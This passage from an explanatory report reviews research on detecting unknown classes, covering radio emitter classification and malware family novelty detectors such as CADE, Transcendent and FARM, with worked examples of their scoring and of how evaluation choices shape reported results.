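Researchers outside the military mostly use civilian signals, which they can simulate or record themselves. In *Open Set Wireless Standard Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Shebert, Martone and Buehrer (2021) trained a neural network on simulated signals from seven known classes: 4G and 5G transmissions to and from phones, Wi-Fi 6, Bluetooth and a narrowband standard for connected devices. Each example lasted a millisecond and included simulated noise, echoes and hardware flaws. A closed-set version, which couldn't flag anything as unknown, labeled 94.5 percent of known signals correctly when the signal was stronger than the noise.

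The open-set version gives each class its own score between 0 and 1, using the formula 1/(1 + e^−x), where x is the raw score. Unlike softmax percentages, these scores don't have to sum to 1, so all seven can be low at once. The system flags a signal if no score exceeds 0.9999, which corresponds to a raw score of about 9.2.

Shebert and colleagues tested this version on five classes absent from training. Two were AM and FM signals, and three were generic forms of waveforms that the known standards also use. The system flagged 95.5 percent of the unknown signals and labeled 86 percent of the known ones correctly. Adding the ability to flag new classes reduced the number of correct labels by 85 per 1,000 known signals. However, the researchers chose the threshold after seeing how it performed on the five unknown classes, which no operator can do.

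A follow-up, *Open Set Wireless Signal Classification* (Shebert, Kirk and Buehrer, 2023), suggests that the result was fragile. A real receiver first has to find a signal and filter out neighboring ones, which distorts the signal. The follow-up added these steps and used a revised network, with a threshold that kept accuracy on known signals at about 85 percent. The network still flagged every AM and FM signal as unknown, along with 95 percent of one of the generic waveforms. But it flagged fewer than 1 percent of the other two, OFDM and SC-FDMA, and consistently labeled them as 5G transmissions from phones. These unknown signals had the same basic structure as 4G and 5G and often used the same bandwidths. The average detection rate across the five classes was about 59 percent, but an opponent would care only about the two classes that the network almost always missed.

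They checked signals roughly the way a phone does when it connects to a network. Each standard specifies certain signals for synchronization, and messages carry a checksum, a few extra bits calculated from the rest of the message. The system tries to decode a signal as 5G, for example, and accepts that label only if the checksum is right. A signal of another kind will rarely pass. When signals were strong, this method caught nearly 100 percent of the unknown ones, including the look-alikes.

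On average, checking a known signal against one standard after another takes over 700 times as much computation as running the network. The final system therefore uses the network to pick the one or two most likely standards and checks only those. It labels 95 percent of known signals correctly when they are about 30 times as strong as the noise.

This works because the standards are public. The designers of a hostile radar don't publish such rules, and a radar pulse doesn't need to carry a message or a checksum. Analysts might be able to do something similar for a known radar they understand in detail, if they can find a feature that other signals are unlikely to reproduce.

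*Open-set Classification of Common Waveforms Using A Deep Feed-forward Network* (2021) came closer to radar, since its seven known classes included phase-coded pulses and chirps (pulses whose frequency rises or falls), both of which radars use. The novelty filter consisted of isolation forests, which repeatedly split the data at random and flag an input as strange if only a few splits separate it from the rest. Some unknown signals resembled known ones closely enough to pass the filter, which limited accuracy to 98 percent.

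Al-Jarrah and Alsusa (2026), in *Conditional-Hierarchical Open-Set Deep Learning for Robust Radio Signals Intelligence*, built a three-level classifier for drones, radios and radars. The first level separates drones from ground transmitters. The second identifies the drone's model or, for a ground transmitter, whether it is a civilian radio or a radar. The third determines whether the drone is hovering or flying, or which of eight waveforms the ground transmitter uses. Making each level depend on the one before raised accuracy on one difficult class, a DJI Air 2S drone in flight, from 41.5 to 86.2 percent.

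A separate detector estimates how likely a signal would be among the known ones. It uses the network's features first, then its raw scores in borderline cases. In a test with 1,200 known and 1,200 unknown signals, this combination gave 6 false alarms, compared with 54 for the features alone and 105 for the raw scores alone. All three versions flagged every unknown signal.

A perfect detection rate can mean that the test was easy, and Al-Jarrah and Alsusa don't say what the unknown signals were. Their known signals also came from different sources. The drone signals were recorded at 60 million samples per second, while the radar signals were simulated at 100 million and the civilian signals at 200,000. A network can learn to recognize such differences instead of the signals. If the unknown signals came from yet another source, the detector may have flagged them for that reason.

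The novelty test also comes before the three levels of classification, so a flagged signal gets no partial label, such as "radar, type unknown", even though that could be the most useful thing for a crew to know.

### When a known emitter looks new

A received signal depends on the transmitter, the path the signal traveled, and the receiver. A change in any of these can make a known emitter look new, which is probably the main difficulty in interpreting a novelty warning about a radio signal.

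In the 2021 study, stronger noise led the network to flag more known signals as unknown, because very noisy signals looked unlike anything in its training data. It still flagged most of the unknown signals, so the detection rate stayed high even though a warning was weak evidence that a signal was unknown. Echoes can also weaken part of a signal's frequency range, which caused errors in estimating the center frequency in the 2023 study. At low signal strengths, the checksum method then needed signals about three times as strong to do equally well.

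Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-Anchored Joint Adaptation*, measured how changing the receiver affects radio fingerprinting of individual Wi-Fi devices. They trained a system on recordings from one receiver and tested it on another, with 37 known devices and 77 unknown ones. They gave the system 20 labeled examples of each known device from the new receiver, but set its threshold using only data from the old one.

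The threshold was set to reject 20 percent of the signals from known devices on the old receiver. On the new receiver, the same threshold rejected 25 percent with the full method and 38 percent with a simpler version. The full method gave a known label to only 0.75 percent of the signals from unknown devices. But if it received 1,000 signals from known devices and 5 from unknown ones, it would reject about 250 of the known signals and probably all 5 unknown ones, so only about 2 percent of the rejected signals would be from unknown devices.

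Known and unknown devices also became harder to tell apart on the new receiver, whatever the threshold. To compare methods, Yao and colleagues set a separate threshold on each receiver that accepted 90 percent of the signals from known devices. OpenMax then accepted 26 percent of the unknown signals on the old receiver and 76 percent on the new one. Their own method accepted 2.6 percent on the old receiver and 4.7 percent on the new one, but its results varied widely across ten pairs of receivers. On the two hardest pairs, it accepted 24 and 28 percent of the unknown signals.

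A military can test a new receiver with its own transmitters, but it can't easily collect 20 labeled examples from every enemy radar. However, a change of receiver can more easily hide the tiny differences between two Wi-Fi devices than the difference between a pulse every 700 microseconds and one every 1,000, so the study is a better guide to recognizing individual transmitters than to recognizing types of radar.

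The content of a transmission can also mislead a detector. In *Design Principles of Zero-Shot Self-Supervised Unknown Emitter Detectors*, Krasnov, Milosheski and colleagues (2025) studied how to detect unknown transmitters without labeled training data. They consider it unrealistic to test on devices that all send the same message, which they say is a flaw in WiSig, the collection of recordings Yao and colleagues used. When the messages differed, giving the detector a plot of the signal's values instead of the raw sequence raised AUROC by up to 20 percentage points. A detector that works from the raw sequence may be reacting partly to what a device is sending.

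Repeated measurements reduce the effect of random noise. Al-Jarrah and Alsusa's system takes a majority vote over ten decisions, based on five successive stretches of signal from each of two receiving channels. But both channels are on the same device and may share its flaws. A second receiver elsewhere would be a better check, because if only one receiver flags a signal as unfamiliar, the cause is more likely to be that receiver or its surroundings than a new emitter.

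### Secret modes and public tests

All these studies used unknown signals that researchers could simulate or record, and that nobody had designed to defeat the classifier. Real reserve modes are secret, so outside researchers can't test them, and a military that has recorded one has good reason not to publish it.

Reserve modes wouldn't necessarily be harder to flag. A mode designed to be as unfamiliar as possible may lie far from every known signal, like the AM and FM signals that Shebert and colleagues' network always flagged. The hard part would then be identifying it and judging how dangerous it is, which these tests don't measure. A mode that imitates ordinary traffic would be more like the OFDM and SC-FDMA signals, almost all of which the network missed. Imitation reduces performance, so the opponent's choice between the two depends partly on how much performance they are willing to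 lose. An average detection rate over civilian waveforms can't predict that choice.

A military can run better tests with its own recordings. In a held-out-class test, for example, it removes one foreign radar from the library and checks whether its receivers flag that radar's signals as unknown. This test can't cover modes that an opponent has never transmitted. Adaptive radars make testing harder because their signals can change during the test. Ottaviano said in 2017 that testing was becoming a bigger challenge than development, and that his company and the Navy were still working out how to define success.

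## How do malware classifiers recognize a new family?

Malware researchers can run held-out-class tests on thousands of real malicious programs, but the results depend partly on how they define a family.

### Who decides what a family is

Analysts at antivirus companies group malicious programs that share code or behavior into named families, but the companies don't always agree on which family a program belongs to. Yang and colleagues, who built CADE, found that antivirus products disagreed strongly about which programs were FakeInstaller and which were Opfake, two Android malware families with similar attacks. If a classifier trained on FakeInstaller flags one of these disputed programs as new, the detection is correct under one company's labels and a false alarm under another's. Yang and colleagues left Opfake out of their tests, but someone running a classifier can't choose which programs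 it receives.

Automatic labeling adds errors. One large public collection of Windows malware had 8,417 programs in a family called "high", which doesn't exist. Software had misread the verdict "Malicious (High Confidence)" in reports from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products.

Programs within one family can also differ a lot. *MAD-OOD* (2025) argues that novelty detectors do poorly on malware because a single variant doesn't represent its family. A detector can measure how much a rewritten program differs from the original, but whether it belongs to a new family is partly a matter of convention.

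Tests of family classifiers usually include only malicious programs, on the assumption that another tool has already separated them from harmless ones. When a classifier fails to recognize a new family in such a test, it gives a malicious program the wrong family name but does not label it harmless.

### How CADE measures distance

CADE runs alongside an ordinary classifier. Its main test used 1,340 features of each Android program, such as whether the program requests permission to send text messages. Distance is a poor guide to similarity between lists of features this long, so CADE first learns to compress each list into seven numbers.

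1. Train an autoencoder to compress and rebuild the programs, with an added penalty called a contrastive loss. For two programs at distance d in the compressed space, the penalty is d² if they belong to the same family. If they belong to different families, it is (10 − d)² when d is below 10 and zero otherwise.
2. Average the compressed training programs of each family to find its center, or centroid.
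3. Measure how far each training program lies from its family's centroid, and take the median of these distances. Then take the median gap between the individual distances and that median, and multiply it by 1.4826. The result is the median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of spread that a few odd programs barely affect.
4. Score a new program against each family by taking the gap between its distance to the centroid and the family's median distance, then dividing by the family's MAD.
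5. Flag the program if its lowest score exceeds 3.5.

The penalty pulls members of a family together and pushes families apart. For example, two ransomware programs at distance 3 add 9 to the penalty. A ransomware program and a password stealer add 16 at distance 6 and nothing at distance 12.

Suppose that five ransomware programs lie 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5 from their centroid. The median distance is 1.0. The gaps from it are 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0.1 and 0.5, whose median is 0.2, so the MAD is 1.4826 × 0.2 = 0.297. A new program might then score as follows, with invented values for the other two families:

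| Family | New program's distance | Family's median distance | MAD | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.297 | 5.1 |
| Password theft | 6.8 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 6.0 |
| Advertising | 7.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 11.0 |

The lowest score is 5.1, so CADE flags the program. Dividing by the MAD gives each family its own limit. CADE would accept a program within about 2.0 of the ransomware centroid, but within 4.8 of the centroid of the more varied password stealers. Because the formula counts gaps in both directions, a program unusually close to a centroid can also get a high score.

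CADE then ranks the flagged programs by their distance from the nearest centroid, so that analysts with little time see the strangest ones first. This order helps an opponent whose new family barely crosses the threshold, because its programs will be near the bottom of the list.

### Listing the features that differ

CADE also lists the features that set a flagged program apart from its nearest family. It uses the training program closest to that family's centroid as a reference. It then looks for a small set of features whose values, if copied from the reference program, would bring the flagged program close to the centroid.

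Many explanation methods instead look for changes that would move an input across a classifier's decision boundary. Yang and colleagues found that this worked badly because flagged programs often lie too far from the boundary for a few changes to move them across. They tested both approaches on FakeDoc, an Android malware family they had left out of training. Its programs were 5.36 from the nearest centroid on average. Replacing the features that CADE selected, about 45 per program, reduced the average distance to 0.07. Replacing the same number of features chosen by a boundary method reduced it only to 3.96, and replacing randomly chosen features didn't reduce it.

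For one FakeDoc program, the nearest known family was GingerMaster. CADE listed 42 features that set the program apart, many of which concerned reading, writing and sending text messages. According to outside reports, FakeDoc signs victims up for paid services by text message, so the listed features reflected a real difference in what the program does.

CADE did less well on network attacks. Replacing the selected features reduced the average distance from 11.7 to 2.3, but only 1.4 percent of the altered examples came close enough for CADE to accept them, compared with 98 percent for FakeDoc.

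A list of features can also explain CADE's distance without explaining what confused the classifier. *DREAM* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2024) tested this by replacing the listed features and comparing the altered program with the known family's training programs. With CADE's features, only 17 percent of the training programs looked at least as strange as the altered one, compared with 33 percent with features chosen by DREAM's method. However, the test measured strangeness with DREAM's own score, which probably favored its method.

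### How Transcendent evaluates a prediction

Transcend, a system from 2017, checks whether a program fits the class the classifier predicted for it. Barbero and colleagues developed it into Transcendent. Both measure how strange a program is for a given class, using a score that can come from the classifier itself. They then compute a p-value, which is the share of earlier programs in the predicted class that are at least as strange as the new one.

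Suppose the classifier labels a program ransomware and gives it a strangeness of 4.0. Ten earlier ransomware programs had values of 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 1.9, 2.2, 2.7, 3.4 and 4.8. One of the ten is at least 4.0, so the p-value is 0.1.

Transcendent calls this p-value the prediction's credibility. It also computes a p-value for every other class and defines confidence as 1 minus the largest of them. If the other two p-values are 0.02 and 0.01, the confidence is 0.98. The program therefore fits ransomware much better than it fits the other families, but it doesn't fit ransomware well. Softmax percentages can reflect only the first fact. A program that fits two families well might have p-values of 0.6 and 0.5, giving it a high credibility of 0.6 but a confidence of only 0.5.

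Each class has its own credibility threshold. If the threshold for ransomware is 0.15, a program classified as ransomware with a lower credibility goes into quarantine until an analyst or another tool can examine it. About 15 percent of ordinary ransomware would go there too, if there are many earlier programs to compare against and the family hasn't changed. Barbero and colleagues chose thresholds that gave the best results on accepted predictions while rejecting fewer than 15 percent of the calibration programs.

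The original Transcend had to retrain the classifier once for every program in the training data. Barbero and colleagues estimated that this would take 1.9 years of processor time on their data. Setting aside one part of the training data for calibration reduced the time to 11.5 hours.

### The first results

Both teams reported F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. When the task is to flag new families, precision is the share of flagged programs that are new, and recall is the detection rate. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). In the earlier example, 10 of the 100 programs were new, and the system flagged 15 programs, of which 6 were new. Its precision was 0.4, its recall was 0.6 and its F1 was 0.48.

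Yang and colleagues tested CADE on 3,317 programs from eight Android families, leaving out one family at a time and training on the older programs. CADE's average F1 was 0.96, compared with 0.80 for Transcend and 0.72 for an ordinary autoencoder. Barbero and colleagues later objected that the comparison used an arbitrary measure of strangeness for Transcend and omitted its thresholds.

CADE also did well on a security company's Windows malware. Trained on 10 families and tested with 160 unseen ones, it had an F1 of 0.95. With 15 families in training, F1 fell to 0.87. Yang and colleagues found that some later programs from known families had drifted further from the training data than programs from new families.

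Barbero and colleagues tested Transcendent on a different task, telling malicious Android apps from harmless ones. They trained a classifier on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next four years. Its F1 for detecting malware averaged 0.48. When the best version of Transcendent quarantined doubtful predictions, the average F1 on the rest was 0.95. Rejecting apps based on the classifier's own low probabilities instead raised the average F1 only to 0.53.

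For two versions of Transcendent, the quarantined predictions had an F1 of zero, and Barbero and colleagues concluded that all of these predictions would have been wrong. That doesn't follow, because F1 doesn't count harmless apps that the classifier correctly labels harmless. The classifier would have missed all the quarantined malware, but it may have labeled some of the quarantined harmless apps correctly.

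### Why later tests gave CADE lower scores

In *Addressing Malware Family Concept Drift with Triplet Autoencoder*, Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón (2025) tested CADE on the same eight Android families, again training on older programs. CADE's average F1 was 0.62, while the best version of their own method reached 0.81.

Their method trains an autoencoder on three programs at a time, two from one family and one from another. If D is the squared distance between two compressed programs, the penalty is

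max(0, D(same family) − D(different families) + α)

where α is a required margin. CADE's penalty pulls every pair from the same family toward zero distance, even if the two are quite different variants. The triplet penalty only requires them to be closer to each other, by the margin, than to a program from another family.

The best version also looks for dense clusters within each family, such as the two it found in FakeInstaller, and gives each cluster its own centroid and threshold. Most of the gain over CADE came from the network and how it was trained rather than from this clustering, since the triplet network still averaged 0.78 with CADE's MAD rule.

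The table shows the results for each family. The last column gives the F1 of a system that flags everything, calculated from the number of programs in each test.

| Family left out | New programs | Known programs in test | CADE | Triplet method with clusters | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeInstaller | 925 | 478 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| DroidKungFu | 667 | 529 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
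| Plankton | 625 | 538 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| GingerMaster | 339 | 595 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| BaseBridge | 330 | 597 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| Iconosys | 152 | 632 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Kmin | 147 | 633 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| FakeDoc | 132 | 636 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| Average | | | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.53 |

CADE scores only somewhat better than flagging everything would, and its scores mostly fall as the new family gets smaller. This suggests that CADE caught most of the new programs but also raised many false alarms. A few hundred false alarms reduce precision much more when there are 132 new programs to find than when there are 925.

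The two studies probably also differed in which programs they counted as detections. Yang and colleagues assumed an analyst would work down the ranked list and reported the F1 at the best stopping point. With Iconosys left out, nearly all of its 152 programs ranked at the top, so stopping after about 150 gave an F1 of 0.98. Guldemir and colleagues appear to have counted every program beyond the threshold. If CADE flagged all 152 Iconosys programs and about 420 programs from known families ranked below them, the F1 would be 0.42, which matches the table, so the same detector could have produced both results.

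The higher score is relevant to an analyst who checks each program in turn, because the analyst might notice a long run of false alarms and stop near the best place. A system that quarantines everything above the threshold would do much worse. Differences in how the two teams set up and trained CADE may also have contributed.

Results from He and colleagues give this explanation some support. They used the same eight families and measured AUROC, which depends on the ranking and not on the threshold. With the kind of features Yang and colleagues used, CADE did about as well as their own system, DREAM. With more complex features, such as raw sequences of program instructions, CADE's performance could drop by 26.5 percent. They attribute the drop to CADE's independence from the classifier, because what confuses a classifier depends on the features it uses. DREAM therefore rebuilds each program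 with an autoencoder and checks whether the classifier treats the rebuilt version the same way.

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) got a much weaker result in *Residual Community Prototypes Under-Reject Held-Out Malware Families in FCG-MFD*. They represented each program as a map of which functions call which others, and set a threshold that accepted about 95 percent of known programs. It rejected only 4.5 percent of the programs from new families, slightly less than the share of known programs it rejected. Their underlying classifier was poor even on known families, so the result is little evidence about better systems. But it clearly shows that a detector can have a false alarm rate close to its target and still be useless for detecting new families.

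### A new family made of familiar parts

*FARM*, a later paper by the same team, applies the triplet method to Windows malware. The team trained the system on eight families and tested it on 500 programs from each of eight others. It flagged 84 percent of the test programs overall, including all 500 from one family and 499 from another, but only 98, or 20 percent, from the vobfus family.

Vobfus often installs other malware, including two families in the training set, fareit and zbot. The team suggests that this overlap made vobfus look familiar. To check, they retrained the network without one or both of these families and plotted the results. Vobfus lay close to whichever family remained in training and formed a separate group when they removed both.

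This is good evidence that the network confused vobfus with those two families, but weaker evidence about why. The features describe properties of the file, such as its size, its sections and the system functions it imports, not what the program does when it runs. Vobfus may resemble fareit and zbot for a reason other than installing them, such as similar code.

In the same study, the detector CADE missed less of vobfus. It flagged an average of 96 percent of the programs in each new family, and with eight families, that average is possible only if it flagged at least 69 percent of vobfus. However, only 64 percent of the programs CADE flagged were new, compared with 84 percent for FARM, so it caught more of vobfus partly because it flagged more programs of every kind.

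FARM also flagged 32 percent of newer programs from the eight families it already knew. For one of those families, upatre, it flagged 72 percent. By this measure, the newer upatre programs looked much less familiar than vobfus did.

FARM can add a new family provisionally once it finds a cluster of at least 10 flagged programs, and it retrains the network after collecting at least 100. The provisional version recognized vobfus with an F1 of only about 0.6, but retraining raised this to 0.99. The features therefore contained enough information to recognize vobfus, but the network needed examples to learn to use it. Those examples accumulate slowly when a detector misses most of them. At a detection rate of 20 percent, about 500 vobfus programs would have to appear before the system had flagged 100, although the provisional version would shorten the wait.

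An opponent could reuse parts of known malware to fool a novelty detector, though nothing suggests that vobfus's developers were trying to do this. A program built this way will probably still get a malicious label, so the defender may block it without realizing that it belongs to a new family.

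## Do malware novelty warnings stay reliable over time?

In most tests of family classifiers, researchers train a detector once and check it on one later set of programs. A company may rely on the same detector's warnings for years, while malware and ordinary apps both change and most true labels remain unknown. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) introduced AURORA, a way to study this problem, in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*. Their expanded 2026 version examines whether Android malware classifiers assign the lowest confidence to the apps they misclassify, and whether that holds from month to month.

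### Thirty months of Android apps

The main dataset, Hypercube, contains apps from 2021 to 2024, about a tenth of them malicious. Each classifier trains on 67,953 apps from 2021 and then labels later ones as malicious or harmless. The first half of 2022 serves for choosing settings, and the results cover the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024. Each month has three steps:

1. Set a threshold using the uncertainty scores from the previous six months, without their true labels. The threshold is the 2,400th-highest score, which would have flagged an average of 400 apps a month.
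2. Label the apps that arrive during the month, but abstain on those with scores above the threshold.
3. At the end of the month, obtain true labels for the 400 most uncertain apps and retrain the classifier.

Herzog and colleagues calculated the abstentions afterwards from stored scores, so abstaining doesn't affect retraining. The figure of 400 comes from earlier research and represents how many analysts could examine. For scale, the security company Kaspersky counted 815,735 new malicious installation packages for mobile devices in 2025.

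The study covers ten classifiers. The simplest, Drebin, is a linear classifier that uses features such as the permissions an app requests. DeepDrebin is a neural network that uses the same kind of features. CADE and a similar system called HCC each have two uncertainty scores, one based on the classifier's output and one that compares an app with the training data. Including four versions of Transcendent, which checks whether an app fits its predicted class, there are sixteen combinations of classifier and score.

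### Measuring a warning score

A good uncertainty score puts the classifier's mistakes at the uncertain end of the ranking. To measure this, rank a month's n predictions from most to least confident, and let r_k be the error rate among the first k. Plotting these error rates against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve, and the area under it is approximately

AURC = (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_n) / n

A classifier that makes more mistakes has a larger area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), even if it ranks every mistake as more uncertain than every correct prediction. Excess AURC (E-AURC) corrects for this by subtracting the area that such a perfect ranking of the same predictions would give, so its best possible value is zero.

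A simpler measure is the share of the month's errors that lie within the review budget, here the 400 most uncertain apps.

Suppose a classifier labels ten apps and gets two wrong, and analysts can review two. Score A ranks the mistakes second and ninth in confidence. The error rates among the most confident one, two, three and so on up to ten apps are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5, 1/6, 1/7, 1/8, 2/9 and 2/10, which average 0.214. A perfect ranking would put both mistakes last, so the first eight rates would be zero and the last two 1/9 and 2/10, for an average of 0.031. The excess area is the difference between the two averages, 0.183.

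| Ranking | Positions of the two mistakes | Excess area | Mistakes caught by two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 2nd and 9th | 0.183 | 1 of 2 |
| Score B | 7th and 8th | 0.050 | 0 of 2 |
| Random order, on average | any | 0.169 | 0.4 of 2 |
| Perfect | 9th and 10th | 0 | 2 of 2 |

Score A has a worse excess area than a random order because the mistake in second place raises the error rate at almost every level of coverage. But using score A catches one mistake within the review budget, while using score B catches none. Excess area is therefore more relevant to someone who will trust the most confident predictions, and the share of mistakes caught is more relevant to someone assigning reviews.

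Both measures depend only on the order of the scores. Developers can often adjust a classifier so that predictions made with 90 percent confidence are right about 90 percent of the time, but the usual adjustments don't change the order, so they can't improve either measure.

### How many errors the warnings caught

The 400 most uncertain apps contained between 17 and 31 percent of each month's errors on average, depending on the classifier and score. On average, 400 randomly chosen apps would have contained 11.7 percent.

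The classifiers typically mislabeled about 8 percent of apps. In a month with 3,400 apps, that would be 272 errors. Reviewing 400 apps at random would find about 32 of them. Using the weakest score to choose the 400 apps would find 46, and using the strongest would find 84. With a perfect score, the 400 reviews would cover all 272. Even with the strongest score, 188 errors would go unreviewed, and 316 of the 400 reviews would go to correctly labeled apps.

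The lowest excess area was about 0.045. At an 8 percent error rate, a random ranking would give roughly 0.077, so the best ranking was clearly useful but far from perfect. For thirteen of the sixteen scores, 3.4 to 7.0 percent of the most confident tenth of predictions were wrong.

Better classification didn't guarantee better warnings. DRMD, a classifier trained by reinforcement learning, had the highest F1 at every labeling budget, but DeepDrebin or a Transcendent version of it always had the lowest excess area. The two measures of warnings also ranked the classifiers differently. When only 200 apps a month received labels, the classifier RAMDA caught 19.2 percent of errors within its budget, the largest share, but had the third-worst excess area.

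### Why abstaining can lower F1

In nine of the sixteen combinations, abstention lowered F1 on the apps the classifier still labeled, even though every score caught more errors than chance. F1 doesn't count harmless apps labeled correctly, so it can fall if the classifier abstains on too much of the malware it would have detected.

Suppose that 300 of 3,000 apps are malicious. The classifier detects 100 of them, misses 200 and labels 40 harmless apps malicious, so its F1 is 45 percent. It then abstains on 400 apps:

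| | All 3,000 apps | Abstained on | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware detected | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Malware missed | 200 | 30 | 170 |
| Harmless apps labeled malicious | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Harmless apps labeled correctly | 2,660 | 310 | 2,350 |

The 400 rejected apps include 21 percent of the classifier's errors, compared with 13 percent for a random choice, and rejecting them lowers the error rate on accepted apps from 8.0 to 7.3 percent. But they also include 40 percent of the malware the classifier had detected, so F1 on the accepted apps falls to 39 percent.

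The effect was extreme for HCC on AndroZoo, an older collection of apps, where abstention reduced F1 from 84.5 to 51.2 percent. F1 fell even though 72 percent of the errors were among the 400 apps rated most uncertain each month by the score that compares apps with the training data.

In the example above, the fall in F1 on accepted apps means that a larger share of the malware among them gets through, but the company as a whole doesn't necessarily detect less malware. If analysts label all 400 apps correctly, the classifier and analysts together detect 130 malicious apps instead of 100, and their combined F1 is 58 percent.

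The four Transcendent versions gained 6 to 7 points from abstention. One possible reason they didn't gain more is that Transcendent compares each app only with earlier apps in its predicted class. New malware may get a weak malicious score that suggests uncertainty by itself but is typical of malware the classifier has detected before, so Transcendent is less likely to abstain on it.

### When familiar-looking apps are the dangerous ones

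With CADE's distance score, the most confident 1 percent of predictions, those for the apps that looked most familiar, were wrong 16.8 percent of the time. That is about twice the typical overall error rate, so trusting only these predictions would have been worse than picking apps at random.

For each known group, CADE measures how far an app's distance from the group's center differs from the group's median distance, then divides the difference by the group's spread. The app's score is the lowest result across the groups. Suppose harmless apps have a median distance of 2.0 and a spread of 0.5. A malicious flashlight app built mostly from ordinary code lies at 2.1, so its score is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. An unusual but legitimate scientific app lies at 5.0, so its score is 6.0 if no other group is a better match. The classifier labels both apps harmless. CADE flags the scientific app even though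 its label is correct, and misses the malicious app because its distance is typical of harmless apps.

If evasive malware lies close to harmless software, its distance is misleading evidence that it is harmless. Herzog and colleagues found that errors were concentrated at distances typical of the training data, as this explanation predicts. That doesn't show that anyone deliberately made the malware resemble harmless software, since the features may fail to capture the difference between them.

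Some developers pack or obfuscate harmless Windows programs, often to protect intellectual property. *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts* (2025) suggests that classifiers are more likely to mislabel these programs. In the paper's test, combining a Transcendent-style check with more refined measures of uncertainty helped reject wrong predictions. The test applied classifiers to a different collection of programs but didn't track their performance month by month.

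CADE's distance score had the worst excess area in the main test, yet using it to abstain raised F1 by 4.2 points. Score A in the ten-app example shows how a score can perform badly on its most confident predictions and still flag some errors for analysts to review.

The test is also somewhat unfair to CADE, which Yang and colleagues designed to find new families. If an app from a new family gets a malicious label, the label is correct, so flagging the app counts here as a wasted review, even though an analyst who wants to learn about new families might find that review especially useful. These results therefore measure how well novelty scores warn of wrong labels, not how well they recognize new classes.

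### How the ranking of errors decays

F1 declined over the 30 months for every combination, at every labeling budget and in all five repeated runs. With 200 labels a month, it fell 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points per month.

Herzog and colleagues tracked the warnings separately, using the AUROC for telling errors from correct predictions. With 200 labels a month, the averages for the first and last six months were as follows:

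| Classifier and score | First six months | Last six months |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Transcendent with Drebin | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Transcendent with DeepDrebin | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| HCC, comparison with training data | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| CADE, distance | 0.57 | 0.52 |

The Transcendent rows are for the version that combines five models. In the main test, with 400 labels, Transcendent's ranking of errors also decayed faster than that of its base classifiers, despite its gains in F1. With only 50 labels, though, the ranking decayed more slowly for the Transcendent versions of Drebin than for Drebin alone.

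Warnings can also become less reliable while classification stays good. On an older collection of apps from 2014 to 2018, DeepDrebin's F1 averaged 90 percent with 400 labels a month and showed no trend over 35 months, but its AUROC for detecting errors fell from 0.88 to 0.72. Someone who monitored only F1 would have missed that low uncertainty had become a weaker reason to trust a label.

A decline in the warnings' reliability is hard to notice because the monthly labels go to the most uncertain apps, and nobody checks the confident errors. Reviewing a small random sample of confident predictions would provide some evidence, though most reviews would only confirm that the prediction was correct.

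### Keeping to a fixed review budget

The number of apps arriving each month fell from about 5,600 to 1,700 during the test. The review budget stayed at 400 apps a month, so the share of arriving apps it covered rose from 7 to 24 percent.

Even a threshold reset every month lags behind such changes. Suppose that 5,000 apps arrived in each of the previous six months and the threshold is the 2,400th-highest of their 30,000 scores, so 8 percent of the apps reached it. If 3,000 apps with similar scores arrive the next month, the system flags only 240, although analysts have time to review 400.

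Herzog and colleagues compared a threshold reset every month with one fixed in the first half of 2022. The table shows the average number of apps the system abstained on each month and how many percentage points abstaining added to F1 on the accepted apps. Transcendent is again the five-model version.

| Classifier and score | Fixed: apps a month | Fixed: F1 change | Reset: apps a month | Reset: F1 change |
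|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin | 104 | −2.4 | 333 | −7.4 |
| DRMD | 126 | +0.9 | 365 | +0.1 |
| HCC, comparison with training data | 1,159 | +14.6 | 570 | +4.1 |
| CADE, distance | 196 | +1.4 | 462 | +4.2 |
| CADE, softmax | 775 | −31.9 | 993 | −35.5 |
| Transcendent with DeepDrebin | 288 | +5.8 | 397 | +7.0 |

HCC gained 14.6 points, but this required reviewing 38 percent of all apps, nearly three times the budget. Resetting the threshold halved the number of reviews and removed most of the gain. For most other combinations, resetting increased the number of reviews. Across all sixteen combinations, the average change in F1 worsened from −2.3 to −4.8 points, because abstaining on more apps also removed more correct predictions.

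The number of apps flagged each month can vary widely even when the average is near the target of 400. CADE's distance score flagged an average of 462 apps a month, but its root mean square deviation from the target, which gives extra weight to large misses, was 830. A month can fall short by at most 400, so the score must have flagged more than 1,200 apps in at least one month. With a budget of 400 reviews but only 50 new labels a month, CADE's softmax score flagged between 33 and 2,216 apps a month. Some of this instability comes from tied scores. If hundreds of apps have exactly the same score, no threshold can divide them to match the budget.

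An opponent could also exploit thresholds set from unlabeled scores, though the study didn't test this. If the opponent sent 2,400 decoys with very high uncertainty over six months, they could fill the entire quota. The next threshold would then be higher than almost every ordinary app's score, so a new malware family could pass without a warning once the decoys stopped.

### Reviewers' objections and milder results

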